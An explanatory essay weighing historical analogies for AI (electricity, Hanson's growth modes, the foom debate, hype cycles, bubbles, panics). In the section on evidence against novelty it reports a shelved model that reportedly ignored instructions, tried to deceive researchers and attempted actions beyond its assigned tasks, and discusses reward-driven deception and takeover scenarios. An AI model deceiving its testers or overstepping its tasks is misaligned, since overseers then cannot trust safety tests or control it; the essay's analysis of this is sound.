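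The guide also separates the economic argument from the safety argument, and allows that a reader could accept only one of them. Electrification supports the economic argument, that new capabilities take a long time to change how people work. It doesn't support the claim that people can keep capable AI systems under control, because nobody had to prevent electrical machines from gaining power over people. Someone who gives a low estimate of extinction risk because of electricity is relying on that second claim, so the comparison doesn't justify the estimate.

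### What the two camps agreed on

In July 2025, members of both camps spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future, and were surprised to find none. They published their shared views in November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). The main agreement concerns *strong AGI*, which they define as AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best humans, and can do virtually everything people do faster and more cheaply. Both camps consider AI a normal technology until it reaches this point, and both accept that strong AGI would not be normal at all if companies developed and deployed it within the next decade.

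The choice of reference class therefore depends on a forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can build strong AGI in a laboratory, because it would have to learn through slow contact with the real world. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least fifty years. The three signatories of the statement who co-wrote *AI 2027* gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035, all later than the dates they had given in April.

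Kapoor and colleagues also agreed on the following points, among others:

- AI will matter at least as much as the internet.
- AI systems will probably soon match or beat experts on most of the tests that existed in 2025, yet might still fail to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029.
- Nobody has solved the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend, so developers should not rely on good behaviour as the only protection.
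- AI systems should not control critical systems such as nuclear weapons or government decisions.
- Independent auditors should examine the most advanced systems, and governments need enough expertise to follow what companies are doing.
- A rapid rise in AI's abilities would be especially dangerous if a company kept it secret.

These agreements limit which evidence can distinguish the two views. If both camps expect ordinary, gradual adoption before strong AGI, then observing it doesn't favour either view. Narayanan and Kapoor's position would be seriously weakened if AI systems began to improve rapidly without much experience of the outside world. If companies automated most of their research and progress hardly accelerated, that would seriously weaken the AI Futures Project's position.

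### Adoption and productivity so far

The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming have run the most useful surveys for comparing AI with earlier general-purpose technologies. In the St. Louis Fed's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), they measured how many people used personal computers, the internet and generative AI in the years after each technology's first mass-market version. They counted from IBM's release of its PC in August 1981, the internet's opening to commercial traffic in April 1995, and OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

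By August 2024, 39.4% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI. The internet took about five years to reach a similar share, and the PC about twelve. In the 2026 version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick, Blandin and Deming concluded that AI had also spread faster than the PC at work, though in a 2025 draft they wrote that it had spread only as fast.

Narayanan and Kapoor object that a PC was expensive while many chatbots are free, and that the comparison counts someone who tries a chatbot occasionally as a user. Generative AI also reached people who already had computers, phones and internet connections. It therefore spread quickly partly because of the technologies the economists compare it with, just as radio propaganda could spread quickly once people owned radios.

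Later surveys measure how much people use AI as well as how many people use it. The first row below comes from Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, which they last updated in August 2026, and the other rows from the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*

| Measure, for Americans aged 18 to 64 | Third quarter of 2024 | Second quarter of 2026 |
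|---|---|---|
| Adults who use generative AI at all | 44.6% | 61.8% |
| Employed adults who used it for work in the past week | 28.2% | 39.2% |
| Work hours in which people used it | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Work hours that people said it saved | 1.6% | 2.2% |

Generative AI use is widespread but not intensive. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* that in 80% of occupations, at least one in five workers used generative AI, though in most of these occupations fewer than half did. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that only a quarter of users use it every day.

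Estimates of AI adoption also depend on who is asked and how the question is worded. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 18% of American firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025, while about 41% of workers said they used it for work. Some workers may use it without their employer's knowledge, and the two surveys count a single user in a large firm differently. In November 2025, the Census Bureau stopped asking firms whether they used AI in "producing goods or services" and began asking whether they used it in any business function, so its figures from before and after the change are hard to compare (Federal Reserve, 2026).

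Both camps can find support in the share of work hours in which people use AI, which rose by 2.2 percentage points in seven quarters. If it keeps rising by that amount, it will reach half of all work hours in about 35 years, which resembles the spread of electricity through factories. But the increase was also just over half of the starting share, and if the share keeps growing at that rate, it will reach half of all work hours in about eight years. Seven quarters of data are too few to show which extrapolation is better. Both may also miss work that AI systems do without anyone using them at the time, which surveys of workers are badly suited to measure.

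The effect on productivity is small so far. Saving 2.2% of work hours would raise output per hour by a little over 2% if workers used all the saved time productively, and workers may misjudge how much time they save. The St. Louis Fed reports that 43% of American workers used AI for their jobs in 2026, compared with 32% in the European countries surveyed. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that productivity had grown faster in industries with more AI use on both continents, but could not show that AI was the cause, because industries that were already doing well may have adopted it sooner. It found no clear link between AI use and changes in employment.

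AI can speed up one part of a job without having much effect on the whole. In software, for example, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that AI excelled at self-contained coding problems but appeared to have a modest effect on real software engineering.

A simple model shows how such a gap can arise. Suppose that writing code takes a share *s* of the time needed to release a program, and AI makes that part three times as fast without affecting the rest. The number of releases is then multiplied by

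1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/3)

If *s* is one third, the result is about 1.29, or 29% more releases. Even if AI wrote code instantly, releases would rise by only 50%, because deciding what to build, testing it and getting approval would take as long as before. These figures are invented, but the model shows how a large gain in one task can produce a modest gain overall.

Narayanan and Kapoor can say that their theory predicts this. A firm that gives its programmers AI but keeps its old way of testing and approving software is like a factory that installed electric motors but kept its old drive shafts. The firm will have to reorganise before it sees most of the benefit.

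The AI Futures Project can reply that AI could also speed up the other two thirds of the work by testing software and helping decide what to build. If it made the whole process three times as fast, the number of releases would triple too. AI companies have strong reasons to try this on their own research first. But researchers also have to wait for experiments to run on a limited supply of chips, and better code doesn't remove that wait. Measurements of how much AI research speeds up as AI takes over more of its steps would therefore be better evidence about which camp is right than another year of figures from ordinary offices.

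## Comparing AI with a new species or a new kind of mind

Electricity changed how nearly everyone worked, but electrical machines had no aims of their own. People who compare AI with a new species think it may differ from earlier technologies in exactly this respect. Their argument has four premises:

1. Earlier technologies did not pursue goals. A printing press or a motor served whoever ran it, so its effects depended on what people wanted.
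2. AI systems may pursue goals. People give them a task and they choose the steps themselves, perhaps including steps that nobody wanted.
3. AI systems may become better than people at achieving their goals.
4. If they do, the outcome will depend more on what the systems pursue than on anything AI shares with print or electricity.

If all four are true, the nearest precedents are the arrival of humans and the origin of life.

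The first premise is fairly safe, the next two are forecasts, and the fourth is the most open to dispute. Natural selection made animals compete to survive and reproduce, whereas companies train AI systems to do useful work and retire the ones that do it badly. A system might therefore be far more capable than people without the drives that make one species a threat to another. Defenders of the comparison answer that it could be a threat without those drives, because extra resources and freedom from interference help with almost any goal.

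### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about these precedents on Overcoming Bias, a blog they shared. Their posts fill most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is slang for one AI system improving itself so quickly that it leaves everyone else far behind. The two men debated again in person in June 2011, and Hanson returned to the subject in 2014, according to LessWrong Wiki's page on the debate.

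Although Hanson and Yudkowsky are known as opponents, both thought that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century, that its impact and risk would be almost unprecedented, and that some people should already be working on how to make it friendly. They disagreed most over whether a single AI system could go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful without warning. Hanson put the probability below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

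Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that plans to use its tools to improve one another in secret until it is productive enough to dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build better computer tools. By 1968, Engelbart's team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never came close to dominating anything. Hanson concluded that a useful tool needs thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He saw no reason to expect that a lone AI system could do without them.

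Yudkowsky was astonished that anyone would compare Engelbart's mouse with a self-improving AI. He thought Engelbart had failed because too little of the team's output went back into making the team itself more capable. To explain why this feedback matters, he imagined a labourer pushing a wheelbarrow. At a constant speed *c*, the distance covered after time *t* is

*x* = *ct*

Now suppose that the speed is always proportional to the distance already covered, or *kx*. From a starting distance *x*₀, the wheelbarrow reaches

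*x* = *x*₀e^(*kt*)

which grows exponentially. In Yudkowsky's view, human researchers resemble the first labourer, because their discoveries leave their brains much as they were. An AI system that redesigned itself would resemble the second. He expected such a system either to stall, if the feedback was too weak, or to shoot upwards.

His preferred precedent was the first molecule that copied itself. Before then, a star that burned unusually long did not pass this trait on to other stars, so such traits did not accumulate. The molecule made copies with occasional errors, some of the altered copies were better at copying themselves, and over billions of years this process produced squirrels. Someone who extrapolated the universe's trends up to that moment would have found the idea of a squirrel absurd.

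This example is good evidence that trends can fail completely, but weaker evidence that anyone can make better predictions, since Yudkowsky admitted that he probably would not have foreseen the squirrel either.

Hanson accepted that early life seems to have wiped out every rival form of life, but he thought the gains from later upheavals had spread more widely. Neighbours could copy a farmer's methods or a factory's machines, so the first farmers and factory owners did not capture all the gains. His argument therefore depends heavily on how far AI developers can copy one another.

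### Hanson's growth calculation

Hanson had his own short list of upheavals, each chosen because it greatly increased the rate of growth. He had calculated the figures in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) from estimates of *world product*, the value of everything people produce in a year. For the time before humans, he used the size of the largest animal brain.

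| Period | What grew | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | Largest brain | 34 million years | |
| Hunters | World product | 230,000 years | 148 times |
| Farmers | World product | 860 years | 267 times |
| Industry | World product | 15 years | 57 times |

If another upheaval is coming, and it speeds up growth by as much as one of these did, the new doubling time is 15 years divided by the speed-up:

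- 15 years / 267 = about 3 weeks
- 15 years / 148 = about 5 weeks
- 15 years / 57 = about 14 weeks

Yet when Yudkowsky listed these doubling times in 2010, he gave Hanson's forecast as one to two weeks. That forecast comes from a different model of the same history, so it doesn't follow from the listed times.

The doubling times in the table come from a model that simply adds the old and new parts of the economy together. Hanson preferred one in which the parts can help or replace each other. If *x* is the output of the old part and *y* that of the new, the total is

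(*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)^(1/*a*)

When *a* is 1, this is ordinary addition. A larger *a* makes the switch from old to new more sudden, and an *a* near zero makes it very gradual. The best-fitting *a* for the change from hunting to farming was 2.4, which makes sense because hunters and farmers competed for land. For the change from farming to industry it was 0.094, perhaps because better farming freed workers for industry and industry supplied better tools to farmers.

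On this model, the industrial revolution was only half complete around 2020. The economy doubled every 15 years because slow old growth was holding back a new part that would double every 6.3 years alone. The speed-ups become about 152, 246 and 144 times, and dividing 6.3 years by them gives Hanson's published doubling times of 2.1, 1.3 and 2.3 weeks.

The mismatch persisted in *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), where Hanson wrote that growth might become 60 to 250 times as fast, and that an economy doubling every 15 years would then double every "week to a month". Dividing 15 years by those speedups gives 3 to 13 weeks. Starting from a doubling time of 6.3 years gives 1.3 to 5.5 weeks, which is much closer to what he wrote.

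Recent history casts doubt on the 6.3-year figure. The model puts the growth rate midway between the old and new rates when the change to industry is half complete, so output would then be doubling about every twelve and a half years, with growth still speeding up. But *Hyperbolic growth*, an essay that lists how long each doubling of world output took, gives 15 years for the doubling that ended in 1975 and 20 years for the next. The doubling after that was taking even longer. The simpler model, which gives 3 to 14 weeks, conflicts less with these figures.

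Even the simpler model depends on what one counts as an upheaval. To fit the data, it needs an extra phase starting around 1730, with a doubling time of 58 years. Hanson found this phase hard to interpret and suspected that it only smoothed the transition from farming to industry. If it counts as a separate period, the last two speed-ups were about 15-fold and 4-fold, and the next doubling time could be one year or four. Estimates of the next doubling time from the same history therefore range from nine days to four years.

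The early figures are also fragile. For the period before 10,000 BC, Hanson had only two estimates of the human population. He derived the growth of brains from two fossil trends. The largest animals doubled in mass every 70 million years, and brain size relative to body mass (raised to the power 2/3) doubled every 50 million. The number of brain doublings per million years is therefore

1/50 + (2/3) × (1/70) = 0.0295

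or one doubling every 34 million years. The arithmetic is fine, but Hanson acknowledged that the size of a brain is not directly comparable with the output of an economy, and the 148-fold speed-up depends on comparing them.

Others see growth as one continuous acceleration, without separate periods. In *Hyperbolic growth*, the doubling time shortens from 1,000 years to 600, 200, 100 and 40. Hanson had tested a smooth curve of this kind and found that it fitted worse, with an average error of 10% instead of 1.8%, and predicted infinite output in 2004. In the discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, a researcher who had modelled the same history doubted that elaborate mathematics adds much, because the data are so bad.

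Hanson's calculation is still useful, because all its versions imply that another upheaval like the last few would make growth far faster than anyone has ever experienced. But it assumes there will be one. His list contains only innovations that transformed growth. He himself noted that fire, writing, computers and plastics did not, so a fair estimate of the chance that AI will transform growth would have to count them too.

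He had a reason to expect machines to do what computers had not. About two thirds of income in rich countries goes to wages, so even a very large improvement in mining or transport affects only a small part of the economy. Machines that could do most mental work would affect nearly all of it, and firms could manufacture them much faster than parents can raise workers. His article therefore rests partly on an argument about causes, as Yudkowsky's case does.

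Hanson's list is also not very reassuring about who benefits. He expected people to live comfortably from the wealth robots created, and thought robots closely tied into the economy would be unlikely to exterminate anyone. But he also wrote that humans displaced chimps, farmers displaced hunters and industry displaced farming. If AI belongs on this list, its closest parallels are cases in which the newcomers did well and those who kept the old way of life mostly lost ground.

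### Reference class tennis and the weak inside view

Yudkowsky's *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010) objected to using a list like Hanson's to end an argument. Another LessWrong member had dismissed the idea of an intelligence explosion by classing it with earlier beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of which had come true. Hanson classed the same event with farming and industry. Yudkowsky could class it with the origin of life and the arrival of human designers, and conclude that anyone who expects things to go on roughly as before will look absurdly cautious. Nobody can win this game of reference class tennis, because whatever happens, someone can say afterwards that AI was just like the members of one class and unlike the others.

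He contrasted this with forecasting when a student will finish an assignment, which he compared to drawing another ball from a barrel that has already supplied many similar ones. Past assignments pass his test for a reference class because the new assignment differs from them no more than they differ from one another, and much the same causes produced them all. He saw no comparable set of past cases for self-improving AI.

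Resemblance between cases is not enough on its own, because a class with sufficiently varied members can pass that part of the test. A growing brain and a farming village, for example, have so little in common that AI may differ from them no more than they differ from each other. Hanson's list fails mainly because it has few members and different forces produced them. Yudkowsky's own pair of precedents fails for the same reasons, but he didn't claim otherwise and preferred not to argue from similarity at all.

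What he proposed instead was the *weak inside view*, which he had described during the 2008 debate. In Hanson and Yudkowsky's book, he distinguishes three kinds of problem:

- If each part of a problem behaves predictably, a *strong inside view* can calculate an outcome that nobody has seen before. Engineers plotted the path of the first moon rocket in this way.
- If a problem resembles many earlier ones and people tend to be too optimistic about it, the outside view works better.
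- If the underlying causes have changed, neither method works. The forecaster can only reason about the new causes and draw rough conclusions where the evidence heavily favours one side.

Yudkowsky's example was Moore's law, the steady increase in the number of components on a computer chip. The trend had lasted for decades, but the engineers who produced it were human and all thought at about the same speed. He was confident that progress would accelerate if minds a million times faster took over their work, but he would not say by how much, or even whether the curve would keep its shape.

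This is modest, and hard to dispute in that example. The method is much less reliable when the causes are in doubt. The forecaster decides when the evidence is lopsided enough, and has no record of past successes to check that judgement against. To compare the weak inside view with simple extrapolation, Yudkowsky tried to think of a historical case in which they had given opposite answers, but he could not.

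### Hanson's answer

Hanson thought it was unfair to accuse him of trying to end the conversation. He had engaged with Yudkowsky's arguments for years, and the growth calculation was only one of his own arguments. Yudkowsky conceded that Hanson usually didn't do that, but maintained that he had in one 2008 post. In that post, Hanson had warned that people would make excuses for treating the next upheaval as an exception, partly to show off their inside knowledge.

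They went on to argue about aliens in the comments. Hanson thought earlier contacts between peoples were the obvious guide to contact with aliens. Yudkowsky asked why Hanson didn't instead extend the trend of contacts becoming more peaceful as technology advanced, and predict extremely peaceful aliens. He suspected that in such cases people first reach a conclusion and then look for a reference class that supports it.

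Hanson's more interesting reply was that everyone, including people who reason about causes, has to decide which features of a case to focus on. He gave the example of a hammer, whose weight matters to someone carrying it, its texture to someone who wants to hang it on a wall, and its length to someone holding it up in a thunderstorm. None of these features is deeper than the others, since each matters for a different purpose.

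Yudkowsky answered that people know which feature to pick only because they understand what causes what. Someone who knows that hemlock has killed other people can predict that it will kill Socrates. A chemist who had never seen anyone drink it could predict the same from how the poison affects nerves and muscles. The choice of reference class depends on a judgement about causes, as it does in John Venn's example of the sick Englishman in Madeira.

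Hanson did not deny this. In *Foom Debate, Again*, he argued that such judgements should use concepts that many researchers have already tested on real problems. Economists had spent decades studying what makes large systems grow, whereas Yudkowsky's concepts of "optimization" and "recursion" had no comparable history. Hanson called his three upheavals (humans, farming and industry) a "useful if weak" starting point. Over the past few million years, dozens of factors had become more or less important, but growth had jumped only three times. An AI's ability to redesign its own mind would be one more factor, so he wanted a special reason to think it would cause a fourth jump.

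Preferring tested concepts is usually a good rule, because an untested concept can easily fit the past and fail in the future. But economists tested their concepts on economies in which humans did the thinking, so those concepts may be unreliable when AI does the thinking, however many economists have used them.

Hanson and Yudkowsky also both saw farming as a turning point, but for different reasons. Hanson put it on his list because the economy grew faster after it began. In his 2008 post *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky was more interested in how farming led to trade, then to records of debts, and so to writing, which let people build on one another's thoughts.

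### Whose predictions did better

About fifteen years after the debate began, a reader went through the whole book looking for predictions that events had already tested. Four were fairly clear:

| Question | Hanson | Yudkowsky | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was Cyc, a huge hand-written database of facts, a promising route to AI? | Yes | No | Language models far surpassed it |
| Would copies of human brains run on computers before people designed an AI of similar ability? | Probably | Probably not | Designed AI is far ahead |
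| Would improvements pass easily from one AI system to another? | Yes, because designs would converge | No, because designs would differ too much | Most developers adopted the same basic design, and improvements spread |
| Did progress depend mainly on clever ideas or on computing power? | Computing power and accumulated knowledge | Ideas; a desktop computer of 2008 might be able to run a humanlike mind | Progress used enormous amounts of computing power |

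Other predictions were too vague to score. Yudkowsky, for example, had expected AI to manage without most of what humans had learned. The program AlphaGo Zero, which mastered the board game Go in 2017 without studying human games, fits his view, but language models fit Hanson's opposing view because they learn from vast amounts of human writing.

The reader judged that Hanson had done slightly better overall, but others disagreed even about the table. One thought Yudkowsky should win the third row because companies still train most new models from scratch instead of passing on what the old ones learned.

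Four questions chosen afterwards can't establish that one man is the better forecaster. But the last two rows do bear on the main dispute. If greater ability requires many more chips, a system in somebody's basement can't become all-powerful over a weekend without first acquiring them, which takes time and may attract attention. If rivals can copy improvements, the leader's advantage will probably be smaller. Both make a sudden takeover by a single system less likely, but neither shows that people would stay in control of an economy full of such systems.

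Hanson's successes also came from ordinary economics, such as the tendency of young industries to settle on a standard design. His growth calculation remains untested. When he restated it later in *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, he still expected the next upheaval within roughly a century, with an economy that doubles every month or faster.

### Whether evidence can count against novelty

In 2026, a critic objected that people who believe AI is fundamentally new can defend this belief against any evidence. When shown the record of earlier technologies, they reply that none of those was superintelligent, and when told of an obstacle, such as the time that experiments take, they reply that a sufficiently intelligent system would find a way around it. They also accept that today's AI systems may be comparable to the internet, so nothing today's systems do can prove them wrong. The critic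 added that predicting an unprecedented system by pure reasoning should be even harder than explaining long-past events such as the end of slavery, whose causes scholars still dispute despite having full archives.

Someone replied that history is a good guide to how quickly people will adopt AI but a poor one to whether AI will be able to do all mental work, because electricity and television never had a plausible way of doing that. The same person said there is no good alternative to reasoning from concepts about questions such as whether humans could lose control of AI, and that people should hold their conclusions tentatively.

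The reply is right about what we can't learn from history, but a method isn't reliable just because there is no alternative. The critic's objection also applies to the other side. Someone determined to see AI as an ordinary technology can describe any new ability as a better tool and any accident as an early fault that will be fixed. Both sides could answer the objection by saying in advance what would change their minds.

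AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* reports that Hanson would reconsider his view of intelligence if he saw single innovations that greatly improved a system's performance. Evidence that human brains are designed differently from other primates' brains in important ways would also influence him. He thinks language and culture came from several modest improvements to the brain, which would make the arrival of humans a poor precedent for a sudden leap.

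People who favour the comparison with a new species could similarly commit to what would count against each premise. The second premise, that AI systems may pursue goals, would be less plausible if systems that worked alone for weeks failed only by stalling or losing track of the task, never by working towards something else. The third would be less plausible if AI systems' abilities levelled off near those of the people they learned from. The fourth would be weaker if unwanted behaviour became rarer and easier to correct as systems became much more capable, because developers would still be deciding what the systems pursue.

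OpenAI's experience with its GPT-6.1 Astra model gives some evidence about the second premise. The company designed the model to do more complex tasks without human help and planned to release it in October 2026, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*. It cancelled the release in late September. Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the model had fallen short on safety. Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the model had not followed instructions, tried to deceive researchers and attempted actions beyond its assigned tasks.

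Printing presses and electric motors never tried to mislead the people inspecting them, so their history is a poor guide to how a deceptive AI model can fail, and a safety test designed for them would miss the deception. But deceptive behaviour doesn't show that a model has lasting goals of its own. Training can reward a system for appearing to have finished a task, and the system may then learn to deceive without having any goal beyond the next reward. The comparison with a new species would have much more support if a model's unwanted actions in unrelated tasks all served the same end, such as keeping its access to computers or preventing its replacement.

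The cancellation also fits the view of AI as a normal technology in one respect, since a company tested its product, found it unsafe and held it back. Other animals could not test early humans and decide whether to let them spread. AI developers have this advantage only as long as their tests work, and a model that tries to deceive its testers makes the tests less reliable.

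## Judging claims of a hype cycle or a panic

Some comparisons concern how people react to a technology instead of what it does. People who call AI "just hype" compare it to inventions that investors and journalists oversold. Others call worry about AI "just another panic", like earlier fears about novels, comic books and television. Both claims can make AI seem less dangerous, but it could be dangerous even if they are right. An overhyped technology may be too weak to do much harm, but some technologies that people were overexcited about later changed the world. A fear that resembles past panics may be groundless, but the technology can still be dangerous for other reasons.

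### Gartner's hype cycle

The best-known model of hype comes from Gartner, a firm that advises companies on technology. Jackie Fenn, one of its analysts, drew it in 1995 as a curve that rises steeply, falls and then partly recovers. Gartner divides the curve into five phases:

1. *Innovation Trigger*. A breakthrough or a product launch gets people talking, often before anyone can buy a usable product.
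2. *Peak of Inflated Expectations*. More people try the technology, but there is still more hype than proof that it works.
3. *Trough of Disillusionment*. Excitement fades as projects fail, and some suppliers go out of business.
4. *Slope of Enlightenment*. Early users see benefits, and others learn how to fit the technology into their own organisations.
5. *Plateau of Productivity*. More users see real benefits, and the technology becomes mainstream.

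The height of Gartner's hype cycle curve represents expectations, so "AI is in the trough" describes people's opinions of AI. Gartner says that technologies often take three to five years to pass through the cycle, and that "some fall off along the way". Electricity would have been far too slow for that timeline, since it took about forty years to transform American factories.

Lee Rainie of the Pew Research Center gave the best case for the model. He granted that it isn't specifically based on data, but thought Gartner's analysts often agreed with other well-informed observers. The curve may therefore be a fair summary of what experts currently think of a technology. To use it as a forecast, a forecaster also has to know how often technologies that reach one phase go on to the next.

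### How many technologies complete the cycle

Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for the hype cycle in Gartner's own technology databases and found that the records did not consistently match it. They suggested that researchers keep looking for peaks, disappointments and recoveries, though not necessarily with Gartner's curve. Badenhorst, Mashabane and colleagues (2025), in *Does Gartner's Hype Cycle Theory Match Practice?*, reviewed the literature and found some benefits, but also flaws in how Gartner gathers information and a tendency to oversimplify.

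*8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), by the technology investor Michael Mullany, reviews two decades of Gartner's annual charts. His firm, Icon Ventures, concluded that Gartner's predictions had not held up that well. Of the more than 200 technologies on the charts, only a handful, such as cloud computing and 3D printing, appeared early and then moved through the phases of the hype cycle roughly in order. More than 50 appeared in only one year. The 1995 chart showed speech recognition as nearly mature, but it took decades longer.

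The charts also missed important technologies until they were already common. The writer David Gerard points out that smartphones first appeared on the charts in 2006, already on the Slope of Enlightenment, without having been at the peak.

The Economist estimated in August 2024 that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from innovation through excitement and despondency to wide use, and that about six in ten of those that fall into the trough never recover. If every technology that recovers reaches wide use, then out of 100 technologies, 50 fall into the trough, of which 20 recover and 30 do not. The other 50 never reach the trough, and some of them spread without much excitement or disappointment.

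A 2020 study of 151 emerging technologies reached the opposite conclusion. According to *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025), it found that most passed through all five stages before people widely accepted them. The result may depend on which technologies a researcher includes, since a list of successes leaves out those that failed in the trough. It also depends on how the researcher measures expectations. Shi and Herniman (2023), in *The role of expectation in innovation evolution*, note that earlier studies used patents, press coverage or internet searches, which may not peak at the same time.

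Even a real recovery in expectations may not mean that a technology has improved. In *Mirage of maturity* (2026), Akiyama, Long and Yoshida argue that social dynamics alone can produce the whole hype-cycle curve, including the recovery.

AI's position on the hype cycle can depend on what one calls the technology. In June 2024, Gartner wrote that generative AI had passed its peak, as 404 Media reported in *Generative AI Hype Cycle Is Hitting Trough of Disillusionment*. By August 2025 it was in the trough, according to BigDATAwire (2025), partly because only 43% of organisations thought their data were ready for AI. Gartner's *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals* then placed "agentic AI", systems that carry out tasks by themselves, at the peak. Most such agents run on the same large models as generative AI, so choosing between the two names is another version of the reference class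 problem.

The order of events also fits the hype cycle badly. Shi and Herniman explain that most of the hype curve is supposed to come before the *S-curve*, which shows the share of people using a technology rising slowly, then quickly, then levelling off. But nearly 40% of American adults under 65 already used generative AI in August 2024, a year before Gartner's chart placed it in the trough. The Economist's figure of six failures in ten is a poor guide to whether so many people will stop using it.

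### Bubbles in technologies that succeed

The Venezuelan economist Carlota Perez offered a different model in *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002). She described five revolutions since the 1770s, built on mechanised cotton mills, railways, steel and electricity, cars and mass production, and computers. Each took roughly half a century and followed the same sequence:

1. *Installation*. Investors pour money into the new industries and their infrastructure. Share prices lose touch with profits, and a bubble forms.
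2. *Turning point*. The bubble bursts. Losses and public anger push governments to write new rules for finance and industry.
3. *Deployment*. Companies that produce goods take the lead from speculators, and the technology spreads across the economy, using infrastructure the bubble paid for.

In this model a crash is a normal step on the way to wide use. It doesn't show that the technology has failed.

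In Britain's railway boom of the 1840s, for example, many shareholders lost their savings on a technology that transformed the country. Parliament authorised about 9,500 miles of new line in 1846. Railway shares had started to fall the previous autumn, and by 1850 they had lost more than half their value. Companies never built about a third of the lines that Parliament had approved, but they did build about 6,000 miles of track from the schemes of those years, more than half the length of Britain's present network.

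The internet followed a similar path. America's Nasdaq share index, which included many internet companies, fell by 78% between March 2000 and October 2002, and Amazon's shares lost more than 90% of their value, while the percentage of Americans who used the internet kept rising. People who bought shares at the peak because they thought the internet was important were right about its importance, but they had to wait about fifteen years for the index to recover. Anyone who concluded from the crash that the internet was unimportant was wrong.

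Perez's model is hard to test because it rests on five cases and allows the turning point to last from a couple of years to more than a decade. It also doesn't settle whether AI is a revolution of its own, in which case the great crash may still be to come. In 2024, Perez argued that AI is a development within the computer revolution that began in 1971, which would mean the crash may already have happened.

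Gartner (2026) estimated that if AI providers keep spending at their current pace, more than $3.5 trillion of AI infrastructure could be exposed to impairment by the end of 2030, meaning that its owners might have to reduce its value in their accounts. Through 2030, data centre owners would need $8.5 trillion in revenue to cover announced spending, financing costs and a 12% return.

A crash in AI might leave less behind than the railway crash did, because computer chips become outdated within years while a railway line can last for more than a century. It would probably slow work on new models by making data centres harder to fund. But existing models would still work just as well, so a forecast of a crash is a weak reason to think AI is harmless.

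### AI winters

AI research has had its own busts, called *AI winters*. In 1965, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. The next year, a US government committee found that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and funding for it collapsed. In 1973, the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a damning review of AI for the British government, which then cut its support.

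Funding returned in the 1980s for *expert systems*, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists. Companies found the rules expensive to maintain, and the systems failed on cases the rules didn't cover. The market for the specialised computers that ran many of them collapsed in 1987, and a second winter lasted into the 1990s. *Semantic Web and Software Agents* (2025) examines a less famous later wave, when researchers hoped software agents would act for people on a web labelled for computers to read.

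The AI winters differ from the railway crash because expert systems and early translation programs didn't work well enough to justify the promises. Trains ran well in 1850, but shareholders had paid too much for them. Someone who compares today's AI to the winters is therefore predicting that its abilities will fall short, which we can check by testing the systems.

Both winters also ended. Some researchers kept working on neural networks, the method behind today's large models, when few people wanted to fund the work. This fits what *Worth Reading* (2020) gives as one of Mullany's lessons, that some technologies make progress when nobody is looking. Two winters are too few for a base rate, but they show that Simon could be badly wrong about the date and still be right about what machines would eventually do.

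### Why each panic restarts the research

People who worry about new technologies have often exaggerated too. Americans owned 6,000 radios in 1922 and 44 million by 1940. In 1941, the American paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the hundreds of children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on radio and film. She compared many of these children's habits to an alcoholic's drinking. Many parents today would be glad if their children listened to radio plays instead of using their phones.

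Orben (2020) argues in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* that panics about new technologies follow a pattern. A new technology takes up more of children's time, and adults blame it for something that already troubles them, such as youth crime. Politicians win attention by promising to act, and they pay scientists to find answers. The scientists start almost from nothing and work slowly. Before they reach useful conclusions, people begin to worry about a newer technology, and the money and attention move to that.

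Research can have little influence during a panic, as happened with television. Americans were worried about violence among teenagers, who were also watching more television. A government task force concluded that television violence was a major contributor to violent behaviour, although important earlier studies had found that television did not make children more aggressive. In 1989, a medical journal editorial warned doctors against playing down television's influence just because statistical evidence was lacking. Psychologists then asked much the same questions about video games, and by 2014 they had split into opposing camps over whether violent games cause aggression.

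Orben blames the restarts mainly on a lack of theory. Researchers organise their work around a device and the problem people fear it causes. They first ask whether the device harms children in general. Later they find that the answer depends on the child's age and what the child watches or plays, and that troubled children may seek the device out. But these findings are treated as "television research" or "video game research", so researchers studying the next device start again with the general question. In 1933, researchers studying films were asking whether the effects depended on age, sex and past experience. By 1951, a researcher was complaining that "we seem to go through the same stages" with each new medium.

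Her remedy is to study particular activities that a technology makes possible, so that results can carry over to the next technology. A researcher worried about chatbots might then study what happens when a lonely teenager confides in something that nearly always agrees, rather than ask whether "AI" harms teenagers.

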